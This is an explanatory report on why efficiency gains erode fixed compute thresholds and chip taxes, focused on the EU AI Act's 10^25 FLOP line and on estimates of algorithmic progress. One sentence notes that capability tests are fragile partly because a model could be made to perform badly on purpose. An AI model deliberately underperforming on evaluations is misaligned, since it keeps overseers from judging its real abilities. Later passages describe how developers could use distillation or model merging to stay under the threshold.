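# How efficiency gains weaken fixed compute thresholds and chip taxes

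## What compute thresholds and chip taxes measure

Governments can use compute thresholds and chip taxes to regulate artificial intelligence, or slow its development, through the computing power it requires. A compute threshold is a set amount of computation. Developers who use more than that amount to train an AI model take on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Some proposals would forbid training above the threshold. A chip tax is a tax on the specialised processors that do the computing. The European Union and California have put thresholds into law, while taxes aimed at AI computing are mostly still proposals.

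Compute thresholds and chip taxes usually contain a number that stays fixed until legislators amend the law. Meanwhile, researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, and a dollar buys more operations than it used to. These gains can change which models the law covers and how much the tax restrains anyone, without any amendment to the law.

### Counting operations

An AI model of the kind these laws concern is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. This work consists of additions and multiplications on numbers with a decimal point, called floating-point numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The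 totals are so large that writers give them as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as large.

FLOP/s, unlike FLOP, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; by that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

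For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. Active parameters are those the model uses on a given token, which in some models is only part of the total. The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, but it is good enough for research that covers hundreds of models.

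PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission, the EU's executive, of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times 3.8 × 10^9 times 3.3 × 10^12 is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure. At the rated speed above, roughly 400 A100s would take a week to do this much computation. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

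The European Commission (2025) also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually reach. Neither method specifies which computation to count. Developers usually refine a model after pre-training, the main training run, and Heim and Koessler recommend leaving out this later work. They found that it typically took about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring it. Their advice makes sense when pre-training uses most of the computation, but less so as developers move more of it into later stages.

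### Why legislators chose training compute

A legislator who worries about dangerous AI wants to identify a few models out of thousands, preferably before they do any damage. Legislators could require tests for dangerous abilities, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, results shift with small changes in the wording of a question, and a developer could make a model do badly on purpose. Training compute avoids most of these problems. Developers choose N and D when they plan a run, so they know C approximately before it starts. Outsiders can check it afterwards, because companies that rent out computing power bill by the chip-hour and, as Heim and Koessler point out, can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Only a well-funded organisation can pay for a very large run, so a high threshold does not affect students and small firms. According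 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission preferred one number that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities.

Compute thresholds and chip taxes matter only because training compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training compute grows, a relationship known as a scaling law. Compute is also linked to practical ability, though more loosely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the 6ND formula to estimate training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and compared it with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise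 a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences among frontier models, the most capable of their day, to training compute. Across all 809 models in their study, the share is only 32 percent, and a single company can produce two models whose efficiency differs more than fortyfold. A compute threshold near the frontier therefore sorts models by capability fairly well, but one far below it sorts them badly, because at that level the developer's skill matters as much as the amount of training compute.

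Compute is a less direct measure of risk than of capability. Heim and Koessler link compute to prediction error, error to capability, and capability to risk, and each link is imprecise. Some dangerous tools need very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers repurposed to look for poisons, which found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A developer can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which does not add to its training compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that thresholds written into law are shortsighted.

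Heim and Koessler accept most of these facts but draw a milder conclusion. They treat the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself then determine what safeguards its developer owes. A first filter can be crude, so their approach addresses the complaint that compute is a crude measure. It addresses less well the complaint that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, because models below the threshold aren't examined.

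### How a fixed line fails in two directions

Two quantities change while a compute threshold stays fixed. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, and it improves with better methods and data. Price-performance is the amount of computation one dollar buys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how price-performance determines the computation a developer can buy with a given budget, and how algorithmic efficiency determines the performance that computation achieves. A simplified version of the model can be written as two short equations.

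E = A(t) × C

cost = C × p(t)

In the first equation, C is training compute as before, and A(t) is algorithmic efficiency in year t, set to 1 in a base year. Their product, E, is effective compute, the number of operations needed to reach the same performance with base-year methods. If developers later need only a quarter of the operations for the same result, A is 4, and a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In the second equation, p(t) is the price of one operation in dollars, so it falls as price-performance rises.

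Using a single A for all developers is a simplification. A differs from one developer to the next, as the fortyfold gaps within companies show, and it may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains in language models between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new network design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger runs. The equations reliably give the direction of change, but they give its size only when the models and the test are specified.

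A hypothetical law sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP because models with the abilities that worried legislators needed about that much computation in the base year. Some years later in this example, algorithms are ten times as efficient and computation costs a quarter as much.

| | Base year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, A | 1 | 10 |
| Price of 10^18 FLOP | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Training compute needed for the worrying abilities | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
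| Effective compute of a model just under the line | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Cost of a run that reaches the line | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Training compute that $400,000 buys | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The threshold is now too high to catch every model with the abilities that prompted the law, because those abilities need only a tenth of the computation that triggers it. A developer can go well beyond them without having to notify the regulator. The threshold is also too low to exempt a firm with $400,000 to spend, as it once did, since that firm now crosses it with a model that may be quite ordinary for its day.

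No single change to the threshold fixes both problems. Lowering it covers the capable models that had fallen below it but also brings in even more small developers, while raising it relieves those developers but exempts more of the capable models. Heim and Koessler stress that cheaper chips don't change how dangerous a model of a given size is. They only increase the number of people who can afford to train one. A regulator who raises the threshold because computation has become cheap reduces paperwork but accepts more risk. Evidence that models of that size have turned out to be harmless is a better reason to raise it.

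How much the first failure matters depends on what the law is for. Pilz and colleagues observe that efficiency gains help all developers. Small developers can reach performance that was previously out of their reach, while the largest spenders use the same methods to go further and so are likely to meet new dangers first. As long as the biggest runs keep growing, a fixed threshold still covers them, so it remains useful for giving regulators early notice of new abilities, but it becomes much less effective at keeping a particular ability out of general circulation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which analyses a ban on training above a set amount of compute, argues that legislators would have to keep lowering the limit and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, it adds,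 control through compute would probably become infeasible.

### Taxing the chips

A tax acts on the second equation by raising p(t), so that a given budget buys fewer operations. Governments mostly tax to raise money, and many proposals for taxing AI aim to do the same or to compensate people whom the technology harms. But economists since Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920, have also defended taxes as a way to discourage activities that harm other people, and the standard example is factory smoke. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, extend this reasoning to catastrophic risk. The developer of a frontier model keeps the profits, while the risk of disaster falls on society and plays no part in the decision to build a larger model. They would tax use where harm grows with use, but where harm comes from production, as when training a very large model is itself dangerous, a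 tax on inputs fits better, and chips are the main input.

Even opponents grant that a compute tax would slow things down. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, says in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that some supporters hope to delay job losses and other upheaval by making computation more expensive. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, reports the claim that a slower pace would give policymakers and workers time to adjust, but argues that the tax would push investment abroad. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that the tax would slow automation but objects to the lost output. The disagreement is over whether the delay would be worth the harm, and whether one country could achieve it alone.

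*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress (A) as well as growth in computation (C), because researchers need chips to test new methods. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien presents an economic model of an AI race in which developers divide their computation between performance and safety. In that model, higher compute prices make the outcome safer if the computation needed for safety rises rapidly with performance. Nobody has shown that real AI development meets that condition.

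Chips are also easier to find than computations. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, as Barnett notes, so a tax collected from the factories would fall on few companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a tax on manufacture or sale would also create a record of where the chips are.

A rich developer can pay a chip tax and carry on, which a ban would not allow. Setting the tax correctly would require an estimate of the harm, which for catastrophic risk is close to guesswork. Cheaper chips and better algorithms also weaken the tax, as they do thresholds, because both reduce what a developer pays for a given capability. How quickly the tax weakens depends partly on how the law states the rate.

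A specific tax is a fixed sum per unit, such as $5,000 per chip whether the chip sells for $20,000 or $40,000.

An ad valorem tax is a percentage of the price. At 10 percent, the buyer of a $20,000 chip owes $2,000 and the buyer of a $40,000 chip owes $4,000.

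## How fast algorithms and chips are improving

How quickly a compute threshold or a chip tax weakens depends on how fast algorithms become more efficient and how fast the price of computation falls. Prices appear on invoices, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models that reached the same performance with different amounts of computation. Their estimates of its growth range from about 3 times a year to about 60 times a year. At the low end, developers need a tenth of the original computation to reach the same performance after a little more than two years, and at the high end after about seven months.

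### The record from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models and kept about 231 for which they knew the parameter count, amount of training data, publication date and perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. They used perplexity scores on two sets of Wikipedia articles and a collection called the Penn Treebank. Researchers had tested models on all three for many years, so old and new models could be compared on the same texts.

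To separate better methods from bigger runs, they began with a scaling law, here in simplified form:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity), and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The researchers fit the constants a, b, α and β to the data. A larger model or more data lowers L. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year, and worked out how fast that value had to grow to match the scores. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In doubling times,

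1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_C, T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective compute, effective parameters and effective data. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The median estimate was 8.4 months, from a statistical model they preferred among about 90 versions because it was among the best at predicting scores left out of the fitting. Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, and the two ends of the interval correspond to 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold gains. Growth in training compute contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement in performance over the same years.

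The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later work such as teaching a model to reason step by step. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has shown that this assumption can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether the developers with the best methods were running the larger or the smaller models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, the research group most of the paper's authors belonged to, accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

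### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates the sources of that gain. The researchers first ran ablation experiments, replacing one component of a small modern transformer with its older equivalent and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the components saved less than a factor of two. Together they made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so some of the improvements overlap. The researchers judged that innovations they had not tested could add less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore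 explain an efficiency gain of less than 100 times, compared with the estimated 22,000.

They next trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the gap between the two designs widened as the models grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the two curves to the largest runs of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88 percent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

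The total is still well short of 22,000. The conclusion concerns runs of 10^23 FLOP, but none of the experiments went beyond about 10^18, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating" and would like to see the experiment repeated at larger scale. The legal thresholds are higher still, at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. However, the gap did widen measurably within the experiments. Epoch AI puts the transformer's advantage at 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, so it grew roughly 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

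If gains depend on scale, A varies with the size of the run as well as with the year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model on each token, might save about 10 percent of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP and three-quarters of it in a run of 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would therefore weaken faster than experiments on small models suggest, because developers just under it would get nearly the full benefit. A much lower threshold would weaken more slowly.

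Scale dependence also makes the historical rates a poor guide to how quickly a fixed compute threshold will weaken. Training runs kept growing between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute budgets of notable models, and some of the apparent progress from new ideas may have come from a few old ones that helped more in larger runs. A developer who stays just below 10^25 FLOP gets the benefit of each idea once, at that scale, and the benefit doesn't grow with time.

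This matters more when the models being compared are further apart in time. In another of Davidson's illustrations, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had instead used the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP, matching the result with 2025 methods might have taken 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. The second figure is the right one for a fixed threshold. The difference between the two figures is modest when a company compares models a year or less apart, as Davidson thinks companies do, and very large when researchers compare 2012 with 2023.

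Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research without restricting compute would fail, since developers could get more out of their existing methods by running them at a larger scale. A law that bans runs above the threshold would close off that source of efficiency, while one that only requires developers to notify a regulator would leave it open.

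### Why later estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Several estimates agree with the old rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: an 8-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a fourfold gain per year in 2025, and a calculation of about a threefold gain per year from a paper called *Price of Progress*. *Price of Progress* uses what users pay for openly available models of a given quality and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The three figures describe different things (prediction error in old models, one executive's impression, and the price of using a trained model), so their agreement is less reassuring.

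The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, the analysis draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level. Averaging the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, gives about a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level, or a halving every two months. Using the median slope instead gives a 16-fold yearly fall, or a halving every 2.9 months.

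Each line rests on only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that this method has produced rates as absurd as 30,000 times a year when the points happened to fall badly. One objection in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* was that a few particular models had driven the result. A reply noted that three levels of the index without those models still gave about 16 to 26 times a year. Another objection was that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that newer models more often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the work from training to use. The reply accepted these as important limitations but added that training a model to reason could count as algorithmic progress. The analysis's final forecast is about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent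 interval from 2 to 200.

Even if 60 is too high, there are good reasons for the newer estimate to exceed 2.8. Ho and colleagues measured prediction error on fixed texts and ignored post-training. The newer analysis measures performance on tasks, which post-training improves. It also measures catch-up, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another developer has already reached. A follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation, while a developer trying to do something for the first time has no stronger model to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

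Data explains much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over six years, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two hardly interacted, so the factors can be multiplied, which gives a combined gain of about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

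That is slower than any of the headline rates, as one would expect if architectural gains show up mainly in large runs. But Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection matters most for small models, which can store little, and less for large ones, which can absorb nearly everything. They also point out that much research on model design was meant to stop very large runs from breaking down, not to save computation, and experiments with small models don't measure that benefit.

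Results from Magic, a company building coding models, show how much measured efficiency gains depend on the test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's training method with those behind several leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Magic scored the models by their prediction error on three kinds of unseen text.

| Model that Magic compared with its own method | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
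|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 times | 45 times | 127 times |
| Kimi K2 | 31 times | 41 times | 58 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 times | 35 times | 15 times |

Each entry is the factor by which Magic's method needed less training compute to reach the same error. All the factors are large, but the highest is more than eight times the lowest. They compare developers and don't measure how long Magic took to achieve these savings. A yearly rate based on the best developer in each period would therefore differ greatly from one based on the average developer.

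Epoch AI reviewed published estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient and found error bars stretching from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess, including post-training, is around 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. In one case it checked by hand, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. High rates are hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the newer model's methods would have to be a million times as efficient.

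For a threshold near the frontier, efficiency gains of 3 to 10 times a year seem the most defensible range for new abilities. Gains of 16 times a year or more are plausible for abilities that a stronger model has already shown.

### What the 2026 data on prediction error add

All of these estimates rely on public information about models, and leading companies disclose little. In November 2026, OpenAI released part of its internal record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the prediction errors of the company's base models, which are models before post-training, and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. These errors are also evidence about the pace of progress.

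The figures are log-perplexities. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over every token in the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

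*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same body of OpenAI's own code. The paper is by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

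Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in effective compute normally reduces error by less than the one before. In Magic's runs, error on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194 as compute rose from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP in roughly tenfold steps. For OpenAI's error to fall faster, its effective compute must have grown much faster than before, unless something is wrong with the measurement.

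The OpenAI record does not show how much of that growth came from better algorithms and how much from larger runs, because it gives each model's date but not its training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would settle most of the question. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar scores. If OpenAI disclosed the training compute for both, dividing GPT-4.5's figure by GPT-5.5's would directly measure the efficiency gain between them.

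Without such numbers, larger runs could explain much of the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, in gw's account, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use the computing capacity that had built up. If gw is right, the recent slope is steep partly because OpenAI is working through a backlog, and it should flatten once the backlog is cleared. The average over the whole period also supports some caution, since a fall from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 is roughly 0.06 a year, which is faster than the earlier slope but much slower than the recent one.

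The earlier slope may also be too flat. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the record does not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can appear no better than the old one. Magic avoids this problem by measuring error per byte of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

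Prediction error, or loss, also omits a large part of progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI's, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture this stage at all. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

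Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests that about half of the recent progress in open-weight reasoning models came from something other than better prediction. Among models with equally good base predictions, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) similarly guessed that efficiency gains in prediction error alone were somewhat below 3 times a year, because companies had turned their attention to reinforcement learning and to data that improves performance on tasks.

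Capability indexes show no clear acceleration to match the faster improvement in OpenAI's prediction error. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on this gap. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, a skill that is missed by a measure that scores one token at a time. Until the hypothesis is tested, the 2026 data are strong evidence that effective compute in pre-training rose quickly at one company, but weak evidence that the capabilities achievable under a fixed threshold are now growing seven times as fast.

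### The price of computation

Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every 8 months, and they compare this with Moore's law, the observation that chip capacity doubles about every two years. If the computation a dollar buys also doubled every two years, it would grow by 41 percent a year and take 6.6 years to grow tenfold. With algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, the cost of reaching a given performance would then fall about fourfold each year, and algorithms would account for three-quarters of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

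Moore's law only approximates price-performance, though, because chip prices depend on demand as well as engineering. When chips or the memory they need are scarce, the price per operation can rise even as new chips get faster. At the rate above, a doubling of prices would cancel two years of progress. A shortage doesn't undo improvements in training methods, so a threshold stated in operations can keep weakening even when the cost of computing stops falling.

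Magic spent about $4 million on a run of around 10^24 FLOP on recent Nvidia hardware. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $40 million and one of 10^26 roughly $400 million. If price-performance doubled every two years, a developer with $4 million could afford 10^25 FLOP in between six and seven years. Reaching that threshold would remain expensive for most of that time, while better methods would repeatedly change what a model trained at the threshold can do.

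### How long a fixed threshold lasts

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a constant factor r each year, the time in which a fixed threshold loses a factor of ten in effective compute is

t = 1 / log10(r)

with t in years. The table applies this formula to the rates above. Its last column shows how much training compute a developer would need, two years after the law took effect, to match a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP.

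| Gain a year | Basis | Time to lose a factor of ten | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Small models, 2019 to 2025 (Patel and Han) | 3.6 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.8 times | Prediction error, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 years | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 times | Best guess with post-training (Epoch AI) | 1 year | 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median slope (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
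| 60 times | Catch-up, weighted average (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

The rates won't stay constant, and those in the bottom rows become implausible if extended far. A gain of 60 times a year would compound to nearly 800 million times over five years. But even the slower rates in the top rows are a problem for legislators. If a law takes two years to pass and another two to come into force, a gain of 2.8 times a year weakens its compute threshold by a factor of about 60 between drafting and taking effect.

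The table leaves out chip prices because the thresholds are set in operations. Chip prices matter for the other failure, in which the threshold begins to cover ordinary developers, which is happening more slowly.

### Wider access and greater reach

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, achieve higher performance for the same money. Both follow from the two equations given earlier. A developer with a budget of B dollars can buy B/p(t) operations, which gives it A(t) × B/p(t) of effective compute. When A rises or p falls, everyone's effective compute grows by the same factor, so a developer who spends 100 times as much as another still has 100 times as much effective compute.

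The rate of improvement determines how long the poorer developer has to wait to reach the richer one's present position. If the cost of a given performance falls fourfold a year, a hundredfold difference in budget means a delay of about 3.3 years. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year and hardware progress is unchanged, the delay is about 1.7 years. Gains that depend on scale would lengthen the delay, because the richer developer benefits more from them, and distillation would shorten it.

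A threshold can help a regulator use this delay. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a leading developer's training run that is ten times the size of the threshold. Once the regulator learns of it, the third column of the table gives the time left before someone can reproduce the ability in a run below the threshold. The catch-up rates apply because there is already an example to copy, so that time may be well under a year. The regulator could use it to prepare defences or lower the threshold, since the warning alone gives no protection.

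A fixed compute threshold gives warning of new abilities only if they appear first in training runs above it, which is likely only while the biggest spenders also have methods about as good as anyone's. If compute budgets grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the largest runs would exceed the threshold by another factor of ten about every 20 months. That growth is not guaranteed, and Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

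The biggest spenders don't always have the best methods. Magic's run of around 10^24 FLOP outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of prediction. Magic spent $4 million on it and estimates that matching it with DeepSeek V4 Pro's method would have cost more than $100 million. A regulator who monitored only pre-training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have missed Magic's run.

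## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and puts extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The Act defines those models by their capabilities and uses training compute only as evidence that a model qualifies. The capabilities needed to meet the definition rise as models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

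### From presumption to duties

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. The working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

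According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model, usually its developer, must test it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

*Article 52*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's procedural rules, gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well before a large run, so the guidelines expect them to estimate total compute before pre-training starts, which means the Commission can learn of a model before it is trained. Developers are also expected to report the total to two significant figures.

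A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark scores, or with forecasts of them if training has not finished. Promised safeguards don't count, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change.

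### What counts towards the total

The Act counts "cumulative" computation, which under its preamble includes computation used for all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before its release. Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving out computation after pre-training. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as further development of the same model, so a developer who uses a lot of computation for reinforcement learning can't restart the count by calling the result a new model.

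Other cases are harder to settle. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) worked through many of them for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published their advice without endorsing it. They would count the computation that directly updates a model's parameters. When a developer trains a model with the help of a stronger one, they would include the operations the stronger model performs during this training, but not those used to build the stronger model. They would leave out the computation used to generate a reusable set of artificial training data, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists generating such data among the methods that count.

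These rules make distillation attractive to a developer who wants to stay below the threshold. A small model can acquire much of the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, while its developer reports only a fraction of that amount. Similarly, if a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would, for practical reasons, record the largest figure, 10^25, instead of the sum, 10^26. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide computation, but say they had seen no evidence that anyone was doing so.

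### The duty to update the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold in response to developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", when this is necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". However, the Commission decides when a change is necessary. It would make the change through a delegated act, a rule that it can adopt without a new law.

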